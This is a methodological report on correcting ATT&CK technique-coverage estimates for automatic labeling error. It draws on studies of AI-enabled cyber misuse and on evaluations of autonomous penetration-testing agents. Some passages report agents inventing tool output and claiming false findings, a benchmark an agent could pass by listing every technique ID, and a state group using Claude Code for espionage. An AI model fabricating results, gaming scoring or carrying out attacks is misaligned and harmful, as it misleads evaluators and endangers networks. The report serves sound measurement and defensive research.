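# Correcting AI-agent ATT&CK technique-coverage estimates for automatic labeling error

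## What a technique-coverage claim says and how it is produced

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers do to computer systems. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit research organization that maintains it, describes it as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". The catalogue groups behavior by tactic, a short-term goal such as lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network). A technique is a way to reach such a goal, and many techniques divide into more specific sub-techniques. These definitions come from MITRE's March 2020 design paper, which the security blog TaoSecurity quotes. Every entry has a number. For example, T1587 is Develop Capabilities, and T1587.001, one of its sub-techniques, is Malware Development.

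People who study AI in cyber operations use the ATT&CK catalogue to describe the range of techniques an attacker uses. The attacker may be an AI agent, meaning a language model that runs commands and uses tools on its own, or a person using a chatbot. A technique-coverage claim states how many ATT&CK techniques the attacker used. The count usually comes from a program that reads a record of the activity and attaches technique labels to it. The program makes mistakes, so the count is an estimate. Correcting it requires a clear definition of what is being counted, and then some statistics.

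A large recent example is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It reports 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics, from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An interactive map, the LLM ATT&CK Navigator, accompanies the results. The study concerns people misusing models, not agents under test, although 80% of those people used Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic coding tool. Tests of agents turn raw records into a coverage figure in much the same way.

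### From transcript to count

A coverage claim about an agent starts with a transcript, the full record of the commands, tool calls, outputs and written reasoning in one run. An analyst or a program divides the transcript into actions, the smallest pieces that receive labels. A labeler, usually a language model, then labels each action with the techniques that seem to fit, which may be none or several. The final step is to tally these labels.

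*Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (2025) describes a working version in which software condenses a log into "atomic actions." For each action, a language model looks up likely entries in a store of ATT&CK descriptions, compares them with the action and writes an explanation of the possible matches. The model also receives the earlier actions and the techniques it has already inferred, so that it can follow an attacker's plan over several steps. One wrong label can therefore make the next one wrong, so errors within a transcript may cluster.

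Even experts rely partly on judgment when they assign technique labels. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language models and honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers), quotes Jiang and colleagues, who call mapping behavior to techniques subjective and prone to bias.

The Navigator team produced a summary of each account's activity, extracted the attacker behaviors it described, and mapped those to version 18 of ATT&CK. Because the labels came from summaries rather than transcripts, behaviors that a summary left out could not be labeled, and mistakes in a summary carried over into the count. Guru and colleagues do not state whether people or a model wrote the summaries and chose the labels. They say Claude grades each actor's technical sophistication, but that grade belongs to a separate risk score. They give no error rate for the mapping, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the 482 techniques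 were counted only because of wrong labels.

The team chose the 832 accounts from those Anthropic banned that year because they had enough detail to map. The figures therefore describe well-documented misuse, which may well span more techniques than misuse in general.

### Technique frequency and technique coverage

The same labels give estimates of two quantities. Technique frequency, which statisticians call prevalence, is the true share of actions, runs or accounts in which a given technique occurred. Technique coverage is the number or share of catalogue techniques that occurred at least once.

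In symbols, let there be N units, and let zᵢₜ equal 1 if technique t really occurred in unit i and 0 if it did not. Then:

- the frequency of technique t is πₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢₜ
- the coverage K is the number of techniques t for which Σᵢ zᵢₜ ≥ 1.

A labeler supplies guesses at the zᵢₜ, and the published figures put those guesses into the formulas as if they were the truth.

Guru and colleagues report a frequency when they write that 574 of the 832 accounts, or 69%, used Develop Capabilities. The 482 is a coverage figure. A frequency is an average, so one stray label among 10,000 actions changes it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Coverage counts each technique once, however often it occurred, so one stray label on a technique that nobody used raises K by one, as much as a technique that was used.

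Coverage also grows with the amount of data, because adding accounts or runs can raise K but never lower it. A pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to any single actor. The median account in the Navigator data used 16 techniques, while all accounts together used 482. Breadth varied little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled actors and about 20 for the most skilled. The actor with the highest risk score, a state-sponsored group that had Claude Code carry out much of an espionage campaign by itself, used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and several low-risk actors used more techniques.

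### Choices to fix before any correction

Lateral movement makes up 0.7% of the Navigator's observations, but 6.5% of accounts (54 of 832) used it. The two frequencies differ ninefold because the unit counted is the observation in the first and the account in the second.

It is unclear what counts as an observation, because Guru and colleagues call the 13,873 "observations" in one place, "actions" in another and "observed techniques" in a third. An observation is most likely one technique recorded once for one account. Dividing 13,873 by 832 accounts gives an average of 16.7, almost the same as the median of 16 distinct techniques per account. If the observations were single actions, an account that repeated one technique a hundred times would add a hundred of them, and the average would probably be far above 16. If each observation is instead one technique per account, the study has no action-level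 frequencies, and an account that tried lateral movement once counts the same as one that did it every day.

A technique-coverage claim depends on what counts as using a technique. An agent's transcript may contain a plan to try a technique, a command that failed and a command that worked. A labeler can reasonably mark all three, but readers will tend to assume that the command worked. Published descriptions of the Navigator data differ on this point. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) used an earlier cut of the data, with 793 accounts and a median of 15 techniques. Verizon describes actors who "researched" techniques or sought AI assistance with them, and explains that the data includes both writing code to perform a technique and having the model carry it out. In Anthropic's longer report, the median actor "deployed" 16 techniques. A user who asked for code and never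 ran it would fit Verizon's description but not Anthropic's.

Guru and colleagues call the 482 "unique sub-techniques" in their key findings and "unique techniques" where they describe the dataset. The size of the catalogue shows that this difference is substantive. ATT&CK has separate parts for company networks (Enterprise), phones (Mobile) and industrial control systems, and the Navigator draws on the first two. The counts below come from the release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for version 18 and in the April and October editions of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for versions 19 and 20.

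| ATT&CK version | Released | Enterprise tactics | Enterprise techniques | Enterprise sub-techniques | Mobile techniques | Mobile sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 475 | 77 | 47 |
| 19 | April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 | 77 | 47 |
| 20 | October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 | 78 | 47 |

The 482 are most likely distinct catalogue numbers for both techniques and sub-techniques. They cannot all be techniques, because version 18 has only 293 in the two parts together. They are also unlikely to all be sub-techniques, because the accounts would then have covered 92% of the 522 that exist, and the study's lists include techniques such as T1210, Exploitation of Remote Services. If the count includes both levels, one piece of behavior can count twice, as T1587 and again as T1587.001.

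The difficulty of labeling also depends on whether the labels are techniques or sub-techniques. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) tested language models on records of low-level system events. Accuracy for techniques fell little when the attack broke off early, while sub-technique labels improved when the model could see the whole procedure. A labeler that reads one command at a time should therefore be more reliable for techniques than for sub-techniques.

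According to MITRE's *Version History*, ATT&CK versions 16, 17 and 18 were each current for part of the Navigator's study period. The team mapped everything to version 18 for consistency, but by the time they published on June 3, 2026, version 19 had been out for five weeks. Version 19 split the Defense Evasion tactic in two, as MITRE explains in its April notes, which raised the number of Enterprise tactics to 15. According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, the split also reorganizes Impair Defenses (T1562), a technique that more than half of the Navigator accounts used. Anyone who compares the Navigator with a newer study has to remap one of them first, or a change in the catalogue will look like a change in behavior.

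The coverage percentage depends on the total used. If the 482 includes both techniques and sub-techniques from Enterprise and Mobile, the right total is the 815 such entries in version 18, and the coverage is 59%. Dividing by the 691 Enterprise entries would give 70%, which is too high because some of the 482 are Mobile entries. Guru and colleagues do give a total for one tactic, Defense Evasion, where they saw 32 of the 64 techniques that MITRE lists.

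For an agent under test, the set of techniques that the environment permits is often a better total than the whole catalogue, but someone has to list those techniques before the test. An agent in a laboratory of Windows servers has no phones to attack, so a low share of the full catalogue may reflect only the laboratory. Covering every tactic is not a natural target either, since MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that tactics have no fixed order and need not all occur in one intrusion.

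### Coverage that the environment checks

Some studies avoid much of the labeling problem by deciding in advance what there is to find. For example, *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tests NeuroSploit, a program that directs language models through penetration tests, on a practice network with planted weaknesses. In that study, technique coverage is the share of 14 planted technique categories that the agent confirmed with raw tool output.

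The coverage figure still depends on what counts as use. A table in the paper separates categories that an agent confirmed, attempted without finishing, or never attempted. Claude Opus 4.7, working without NeuroSploit, confirmed three categories, attempted five more without finishing, and did not attempt the other six. Counting only confirmed categories gives 21% coverage, and counting the unfinished attempts as well gives 57%. The paper reports 39.3%, which matches giving half credit for each unfinished attempt, although its written definition counts only confirmed categories. Half credit also reproduces the 96.4% for Opus 4.6 with NeuroSploit, but not every figure in the table.

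The study also shows why tool output is better evidence than an agent's own account of its work. Without NeuroSploit, the models produced seven to nine false findings per run. Dos Santos traces 38% of these to invented tool output, 34% to error messages misread as signs of success, and 28% to credentials accepted as valid because they looked right. A labeler that relied on the written reasoning in those transcripts could mark every one of these false findings as a technique in use. Requiring tool output still leaves some judgment. NeuroSploit also has a second model vote on each finding, yet expert review still found one false finding in the Opus 4.8 run.

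The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counts steps instead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the average number of steps each model completed in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same simulation but groups the 32 steps into 9 milestones and scores progress by milestone, so measured progress here also depends on the unit counted.

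Counting steps requires no ATT&CK labeler, but it doesn't measure the number of techniques, because several steps may use the same technique and one step may use several. Scoring against a fixed list also omits anything the list's designers did not foresee. A study of real misuse, such as the Navigator, has to rely on labels because real attackers don't work through a planted list of weaknesses.

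### How to describe a labeler's errors

As an example with invented numbers, suppose experts have established whether each of 10,000 actions uses a particular technique. Comparing their findings with the labeler's output gives a confusion matrix, a table of how often each true category receives each label.

| | Labeler marks the technique | Labeler does not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| **Technique used** | 80 | 20 |
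| **Technique not used** | 99 | 9,801 |

Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of true uses that the labeler marks, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actions without the technique that the labeler marks anyway, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Medical papers more often report specificity, which is one minus this rate, or 99%. Label precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%.

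This labeler classifies 98.8% of the actions correctly, but more than half of its labels for the technique are wrong. Its labels give the technique a frequency of 1.79%, when the true frequency is 1%. Label precision depends on how common the technique is as well as on the labeler, so a precision figure from one set of transcripts may not hold for another. Sensitivity and the false positive rate tend to vary less between sets of transcripts, provided the transcripts are similar in kind.

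A full confusion matrix would have a row and a column for every technique and would show which ones the labeler mixes up. Because one action can involve several techniques, a separate two-by-two table for each technique is simpler.

Coverage claims also need a measure of list precision, the share of techniques on the reported list that occurred at least once. The technique in the table belongs on the list despite its 99 wrong labels, because 80 others are right. A technique whose only label is wrong does not belong there.

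## How accurate automatic ATT&CK labelers are

Most tests of ATT&CK labelers use threat reports, the written accounts of attacks that security companies and government agencies publish. Fewer use shell commands, system telemetry or vulnerability descriptions. Two searches of the preprint literature found no test on transcripts of AI agents carrying out attacks. On threat reports, the better methods mostly reach a precision between 0.35 and 0.75, so between a quarter and two thirds of the labels they assign are wrong.

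### Threat reports

Papers from before 2025 often report much higher figures, but the labelers did not match them on new data. *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. TTPXHunter, a labeler from 2024, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92% on its developers' own data. A method from the same year that uses DistilBERT, a small language model, reached 75% accuracy. On a different group's data set, the two methods had accuracies of 22.5% and 24.6%.

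Such figures are hard to compare because each group used its own data and selection of techniques. In *SoK: Automated TTP Extraction from CTI Reports*, Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025) therefore rebuilt the methods and ran them on the same data. (TTP stands for tactics, techniques and procedures, and CTI for cyber threat intelligence.) They reviewed 40 papers, identified 16 basic language-processing methods in them, and used two public data sets with technique labels for individual sentences. One, TRAM2, comes from a MITRE project that covers 50 common techniques. The other, *AnnoCTR* (2024), contains 400 threat reports, 120 of which an expert annotated with ATT&CK tactics and techniques.

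The methods fall into three families. Rule-based methods search for indicative phrases and match them to technique descriptions. Classifiers are small language models trained to choose from a fixed set of techniques. Generative language models produce technique IDs in response to a prompt, and the one used here was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

Classifiers and language models did best in a closed-set test, where the methods considered only the techniques present in the data. In an open-set test, where any technique in the catalogue could appear, the rule-based methods beat both. Scores generally fell as the number of possible techniques grew. An agent's transcript is an open-set case, since nobody knows beforehand which techniques it contains. Büchel and colleagues concluded that current methods were not reliable enough for fully automatic use. They add in the notes to their code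 that the comparisons between methods matter more than the absolute scores. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so even the ranking may have changed since.

*Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) reports a best F1 of 72.5% in that comparison. The researchers then ran the same methods, 29 counting variants, on a task closer to a coverage claim, which was to list every technique in an attack campaign. They used 90 reports on three campaigns (21 on SolarWinds, 28 on XZ Utils and 41 on Log4j), covering 82 techniques. They left out reports that print ATT&CK numbers, which would have given away the answers. Each method labeled each report separately, and a technique went on a campaign's list if the method found it in at least one of that campaign's reports.

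As Haque and colleagues added reports, precision settled between 0.4 and 0.8 for classifiers and language models. The method they call the best performer was a version of Llama fine-tuned on labeled reports and given the five most relevant technique descriptions. For SolarWinds, it listed 15 false techniques and missed 10 real ones, so its list was 5 techniques too long. For XZ Utils, it listed 26 false techniques and missed 15, making the list 11 too long. For Log4j, it listed 24 false techniques and missed 6, making the list 18 too long.

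Different methods often made the same mistakes. All 15 classifiers wrongly reported T1190 (Exploit Public-Facing Application), T1059 (Command and Scripting Interpreter) and T1566 (Phishing). All eight language-model methods wrongly reported T1190 and T1140 (Deobfuscate/Decode Files or Information). A majority vote among labelers would keep errors like these.

The language-model methods had higher median precision on the pooled campaigns than in the earlier tests on single reports. The table gives the medians for each family, in percent.

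| Family (number of methods) | Precision, single reports | Precision, pooled campaigns | Recall, single reports | Recall, pooled campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (6) | 55.9 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| Classifiers (15) | 58.5 | 56.1 | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Language models (8) | 66.8 | 72.1 | 44.0 | 56.5 |

The single-report figures average results on TRAM2 and AnnoCTR, and the pooled figures average the three campaigns, so comparing them does not show that pooling makes labels more accurate. The classifiers' drop in recall may also come from a difference in data, since Haque and colleagues trained them on AnnoCTR and tested them on reports from another source.

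Pooling also changes what counts as an error. If a method labels a report with phishing that the report does not describe, the label still counts as correct if another report on the same campaign describes it. Pooled precision is therefore a form of list precision, and it can be high even when many individual labels are wrong.

Haque and colleagues report no false positives for the rule-based methods, which would mean a precision of 100%, but they also report a median precision of 59%. The averaging may cause this conflict, if it gives a missed technique a precision of zero. They do not explain it, so neither figure is a safe basis for a correction.

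Meng and colleagues report precision and recall for newer language models on two kinds of sentence. One data set contains short examples from MITRE's catalogue, which average 13 words and cover 152 techniques. The other contains expert-labeled sentences from threat reports, which average 39 words and cover 121 techniques. They merged all sub-techniques into their parent techniques. Their own method, SAMF, gives a language model notes on how to tell similar techniques apart.

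| Labeler | Precision, catalogue examples | Recall, catalogue examples | Precision, threat reports | Recall, threat reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| TTPXHunter | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| SAMF | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

TTPXHunter was trained on the catalogue examples, not the threat-report sentences, and it leads only on the catalogue examples. The two general-purpose models had no such training, yet they also lost more than 40% of their precision on sentences from real reports. Newer models have replaced both and may do better.

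Real reports also contain many sentences that describe no technique. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models in 53 configurations on 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports. Of these sentences, 795 have no technique, and the rest cover 114 techniques, without sub-techniques. The best F1 was 0.22, from DeepSeek-V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. Larger models did better, but worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought no statistically significant gain. The low score is probably due in part to the age of the models. The sentences without a technique also gave the models more chances to add false labels.

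### Commands, telemetry and vulnerability descriptions

The honeypot survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") collects several accuracy figures for labeling commands and honeypot logs. LogPrécis, a fine-tuned language model, assigns a tactic to each command in a honeypot session and is right more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o reached 87% when choosing one of five labels for a web request, and GPT-4 reached 72% when labeling logs with techniques. Only the GPT-4 figure concerns techniques, and that model is several generations old. Accuracy also combines false labels and missed labels into one number, but correcting a coverage estimate requires a separate rate for each.

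The telemetry study introduced earlier, *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, tested language models on 347 scripted Linux attacks from Atomic Red Team, a public library in which each script is labeled with the number of the technique it imitates. The models read a condensed record of what ran on the machine and proposed five techniques, ranked by confidence. The correct technique was among the five in 67% of tests for gpt-oss-120b, the best of the locally run models, and in 91% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the script specified a sub-technique, the exact sub-technique was among the five in 46% of tests for gpt-oss-120b and 75% for Claude Sonnet 5.

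Precision can be low even when these hit rates are high. Each test has one correct answer, so a pipeline that kept all five proposals as labels would have a precision of at most 20%, and about 18% with Claude Sonnet 5. Keeping only the top proposal would remove most of the false labels but also lose some correct ones. When the models found the correct technique, they usually ranked it first or second.

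Vulnerability descriptions are further from agent behavior because they describe a software flaw rather than an attacker's actions. In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) used 1,207 vulnerabilities that MITRE analysts had mapped by hand. They trained a classifier on 1,086 and tested it on the other 121, using 57 techniques and no sub-techniques as labels. Its top five suggestions contained 67% of the correct techniques, but its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for individual techniques, was only 0.18.

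Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also had a language model label more vulnerabilities. Its agreement with the analysts was about 0.39. Adding roughly 1,000 of its labels to the training data lowered the classifier's macro-F1 by 0.04.

### AI-agent transcripts

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) comes closest to testing labelers on agent transcripts. Its agents are defenders that study an attack campaign and write a detection rule in Sigma, a common format whose rules usually carry ATT&CK tags. The tags written by Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had a precision and recall of 0.79 each when compared with an answer key.

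The benchmark's own scoring, by contrast, gives credit for a correct technique ID anywhere in the agent's output, including its reasoning, and does not penalize incorrect ones. An agent that listed every ATT&CK technique ID would therefore get full marks.

None of the error rates above were measured on an attacking agent's transcripts, where they could be very different. TTPXHunter's precision fell from 0.90 to 0.34 between two kinds of English sentence. A correction to an agent's coverage figure should therefore use error rates measured on that agent's transcripts, or on very similar ones.

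### Kinds of labeling error

Some techniques are easy to confuse because their definitions overlap. Haque and colleagues found that methods confused T1587 (Develop Capabilities) with T1588 (Obtain Capabilities), which both describe preparing for an attack. The distinction matters for the Navigator study, which reports Develop Capabilities for most accounts. Büchel and colleagues give the example of T1547.001 (Registry Run Keys) and T1112 (Modify Registry), which both involve changing the Windows registry and differ only in the purpose of the change. A labeler that processes one command at a time may be unable to determine that purpose.

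However, look-alike techniques explain only some of the errors. Haque and colleagues used a computer to compare the official descriptions of false and true techniques. Of the 65 false techniques on their best performer's three lists, 13 closely resembled a technique that was present, and 38 shared a tactic with the nearest true technique.

A labeler may also find the right technique but the wrong sub-technique. In the telemetry study, gpt-oss-120b included the exact sub-technique among its five proposals in 60% of completed attacks but only 31% of failed ones. Meng and colleagues consider sub-techniques the easier part of the problem because a simple method distinguished them with a macro-F1 of 81% on catalogue examples and 71% on threat reports. The telemetry results suggest that this is not true of attacks that break off early.

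Labelers can mistake an intention for an action. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to list every technique "referenced, implied, or likely used" in malicious code. The aim was a broad list of candidates, which two people then checked. Without that check, code that only mentions a technique could be counted as using it. Failed attempts cause a similar problem, since technique-level hit rates in the telemetry study differed by an average of only 4 percentage points between failed and completed attacks. Labels for failed attempts help a defender who wants to know what an intruder was trying to do, but they are false positives in a coverage count that includes only successful use.

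A tool's name can also mislead a labeler, because many tools have several uses. For example, attackers often use similar network utilities to bring files into a network (T1105, Ingress Tool Transfer) and to send data out (T1048, Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol). None of the studies above measures how often labelers guess the technique from a tool's name.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy document a comparable shortcut in CVE2CAPEC, a program that assigns techniques based on a vulnerability's general class. It gave 53% of the labeled vulnerabilities in its 2024 file the same sub-technique, T1574.007 (Path Interception by PATH Environment Variable). They call this an artifact of the program's lookup tables, since no plausible reading of the vulnerabilities would support it.

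All the models in the telemetry study also sometimes named the right technique but gave the wrong number, or the reverse. Adding a list of technique names and numbers to the prompt raised the technique-level hit rate of the local models by an average of 6 percentage points. Software can easily reject a number that does not exist, but a wrong number that belongs to another technique will pass that check and may add a technique that nobody used.

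A correct label can also look wrong if the answer key uses another ATT&CK version. Büchel and colleagues report that their Llama model sometimes fell into a loop and printed every ATT&CK number. If one such output were pooled with an agent's other labels, the agent would appear to cover every technique.

Some labelers have to choose a technique even when none fits. For one task, *CTIFoundry* (2026), a system that supplies AI agents with threat intelligence, instructs the agent to choose exactly one technique, even if two seem equally good. This makes sense for a test in which every passage has one correct answer. But many actions in a transcript involve no technique, and a labeler that cannot answer "none" will give each of them a false label.

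### What F1 and averages leave out

The corrections later in this report need a labeler's sensitivity and false positive rate for each technique. F1 does not supply the false positive rate. Let TP be the number of correct labels, FP the number of false labels, FN the number of missed uses, and TN the number of actions that the labeler correctly left unmarked. Then:

- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN).

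The F1 formula does not include true negatives (TN). The labeler in the earlier example, with 80 correct labels, 99 false labels and 20 misses among 10,000 actions, has an F1 of 0.57 and a false positive rate of 1%. If the same counts came from 1,000 actions, F1 would still be 0.57, but the false positive rate would be 11% (99 out of 900).

A reader can recover the false positive rate from label precision p and sensitivity r if the technique's frequency π in the test data is also available:

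false positive rate = rπ(1 − p) / [p(1 − π)].

All three values must refer to the same technique and the same test. Averages over many techniques are not valid substitutes, because the formula is not linear and the rates differ between techniques.

The test data must also include ordinary material that contains no technique. *CTI-HAL* (2025), a human-annotated data set of threat reports, leaves out sentences without a technique, as Ryan and colleagues point out. Every Atomic Red Team test contains an attack. Such data can show when a labeler confuses one technique with another, but not how often it finds a technique where there is none.

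A micro-average can hide how well a labeler handles rare techniques, because it pools all the labels before calculating a score and common techniques dominate the result. In Ryan and colleagues' data, ten techniques account for about half of all labels. A macro-average gives each technique equal weight, so it can produce a considerably different score. In Meng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 labeled 77% of the catalogue examples correctly, but its macro-F1 was 0.59.

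Even a macro-average does not give error rates for individual techniques, and most test sets are too small to estimate them. Of the 114 techniques in Ryan and colleagues' data, 56 occur five times or fewer and 27 occur only once. If a labeler found all five uses of a technique, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity for that technique would still extend down to 48%. The annotators could have used another 97 techniques, but these never occur in the data, so the test cannot estimate sensitivity for them.

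### How far experts disagree

All these scores are calculated as if the experts' labels were correct, but experts often disagree. Meng and colleagues give the example of a sentence about an attacker who acquired administrator credentials from a server. One expert might choose T1003 (OS Credential Dumping) and another T1552 (Unsecured Credentials), because the sentence leaves out how the attacker got the credentials.

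Ryan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Average kappa across the 114 techniques was 0.68 after the annotators rechecked 981 sentences with low agreement. Kappa stayed below 0.7 for 49 techniques. The agreement checks used samples of 195 and 98 sentences, so the values for rare techniques are based on very little evidence.

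Agreement was lower for AnnoCTR, where Meng and colleagues report an F1 of only 54% between the sets of techniques that two annotators found in each document. In a 2024 study by Virkud and colleagues, which Meng and colleagues cite, commercial security products from three vendors had no technique label in common for 51% of the malicious items that all three detected.

A labeler that reproduced one AnnoCTR annotator's choices exactly would therefore score 54% against the other annotator. Some of a labeler's measured error reflects disagreement among experts, and an audit needs at least two people labeling the same actions to estimate how much.

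## How false labels on rare techniques inflate breadth

Even when 94% of a labeler's labels are correct, 85% of the techniques on the resulting list can be ones the agent never used. This happens because an agent never uses most of the techniques in the catalogue, and a single false label is enough to add one of them to the list. Two derivations give the size of the effect, one for the frequency of a single technique and one for the length of the list.

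### One technique

Suppose an agent used a technique in a share π of its actions. The labeler marks a share r of those actions (its sensitivity) and a share f of the others (its false positive rate). The share of all actions that receive the label is then

q = rπ + f(1 − π).

The first term comes from correct labels and the second from false ones. For the invented labeler described earlier, with r = 0.8, f = 0.01 and π = 0.01, the terms are 0.008 and 0.0099, which add up to the observed frequency of 1.79%.

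As a technique gets rarer, the first term shrinks toward zero while the second hardly changes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) uses the same formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content to estimate the share of views that go to policy-violating posts. If that share and the false positive rate are both 0.1% and sensitivity is 0.9, about half of the positive labels are false and the measured share is 90% too high.

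Missed uses pull the estimate the other way, but only so far. The relative error is

(q − π)/π = f/π − (1 − r + f).

Misses can remove at most all of a technique's true frequency, but false labels add about f/π times that frequency, a ratio that grows without limit as π approaches zero. The two errors cancel when π = f/(1 − r + f). The labels overstate the frequency of techniques rarer than this and understate that of more common ones.

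The table gives the expected number of labels in a transcript of 10,000 actions for a much better labeler, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.0001.

| Actions that use the technique | Correct labels | False labels | All labels | Error in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 150 | 1 | 151 | −9% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | +90% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined |

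The last row matters most for coverage, because it applies to every technique that the agent never used.

### The whole list

If the agent never used a technique, a given action escapes the false label with probability 1 − f. If errors on different actions are independent, all N actions escape it with probability (1 − f)^N. The technique therefore appears on the list with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nf).

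Now suppose the catalogue has 600 techniques and the agent used 60 of them. It carried out 10,000 actions, each with one technique, and used each of the 60 about 167 times. The labeler is the one in the table.

It marks about 9,000 of the 10,000 true uses. It has practically no chance of missing all 167 uses of any technique, so all 60 reach the list. Each of the 540 unused techniques receives one false label on average, which makes 540 false labels and a label precision of 9,000/9,540, or 94%. (About 60 more false labels fall on techniques that the agent did use. They lower the precision by half a percentage point and add nothing to the list.)

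By chance, some unused techniques get several false labels and others get none. Each has a 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%, probability of getting at least one, so about 341 unused techniques appear on the list. The list then contains about 401 techniques, of which the agent used 60, so list precision is 15%.

A longer transcript makes the list worse even though the labeler's error rates stay the same.

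| Actions | False labels | Label precision | False techniques listed | All techniques listed | List precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54 | 94% | 51 | 111 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 540 | 94% | 341 | 401 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 5,400 | 94% | 540 | 600 | 10% |

At 100,000 actions, the list would contain the entire catalogue for any agent. To keep the expected number of falsely listed techniques below one at 10,000 actions, the labeler would need a false positive rate below 1 in 5.4 million for each unused technique.

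The example also assumes an optimistic precision. At a precision of 0.75, near the top of the range for the better methods on threat reports, the same 9,000 correct labels would come with 3,000 false ones. If those scattered evenly across the 540 unused techniques, about 538 of the techniques would appear.

### Errors that repeat

Real errors are probably not spread evenly across techniques. Suppose the same 540 false labels all fall on 30 look-alikes, unused techniques that the labeler confuses with ones the agent did use. Each look-alike gets 18 false labels on average, so all 30 almost certainly appear on the list, which then has about 90 techniques. Label precision is still 94%, but list precision is now 67%.

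Only the first false label on an unused technique lengthens the list, so for a given number of independent false labels, the expected list is longest when they are spread evenly across techniques. Label precision alone is not enough to distinguish a list of 401 techniques from a list of 90. Doing so requires a false positive rate for each technique, or at least some knowledge of where the errors fall.

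Some evidence suggests that labelers repeat the same errors. In the campaign study by Haque and colleagues, all the classifiers shared some false techniques. Repeated errors need not involve look-alikes, which were a minority of the best performer's false techniques in that study. A labeler may simply overuse a few familiar labels. In content moderation, however, Dobi and colleagues found that most false positives were close to what the policy forbids.

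Repetition also explains why pooling reports need not reduce precision much, and why it did not for the language models that Haque and colleagues tested. Suppose a labeler finds 20 true techniques in one report and adds 10 false ones, for a precision of 67%. Across 20 reports on the same campaign, it finds 40 different true techniques. If it adds the same 10 false techniques every time, the pooled list has 50 entries and a precision of 80%, but if it adds 10 new ones for each report, the list has 240 entries and a precision of 17%.

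The Navigator's published totals allow a rough check on how widely false labels scatter in real data. If 6% of its 13,873 observations were false, as in the example, that would be about 830. If each were equally likely to fall on any of the 815 Enterprise and Mobile entries in ATT&CK version 18, these alone would put about 520 entries on the list, more than the 482 the study reports. So, assuming the 482 includes both levels, either the mapping was more than 94% accurate or its errors tended to repeat on the same entries. We can't tell which from the totals, and repeated errors could still account for a good part of the 482.

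### The same problem in protein identification

Biologists who identify proteins have measured this kind of inflation. Their instruments record a spectrum for each peptide, a short piece of protein. Software matches each spectrum to the most likely peptide in a database, and the peptides indicate which proteins were in the sample. A spectrum corresponds to an action, a match to a label, and the list of proteins to technique coverage. Matrix Science, which makes the matching program Mascot, counts a listed protein as correct if at least one of its matches is correct, the same rule used for list precision.

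Correct peptide matches concentrate on the proteins in the sample, while false ones scatter across the database. As a result, a peptide error rate that is acceptable in a small data set gives an unacceptable protein error rate as the data grow, as Savitski, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) describe in *A Scalable Approach for Protein False Discovery Rate Estimation*.

Jeong, Kim and Bandeira (2012), in *False discovery rates in spectral identification*, measured the effect on the list of distinct peptides, one level below proteins. They added antibody spectra that should have matched nothing in the database to spectra from a mixture of 18 known proteins, so they could recognize many of the false matches. They set the software to accept about 5% false matches. The table shows the results for one run of the mixture and for ten.

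| | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 2,262 | 19,501 |
| Distinct peptides listed | 815 | 1,628 |
| Share of listed peptides that were false | 13.1% | 42.8% |
| False peptides (calculated) | about 107 | about 697 |
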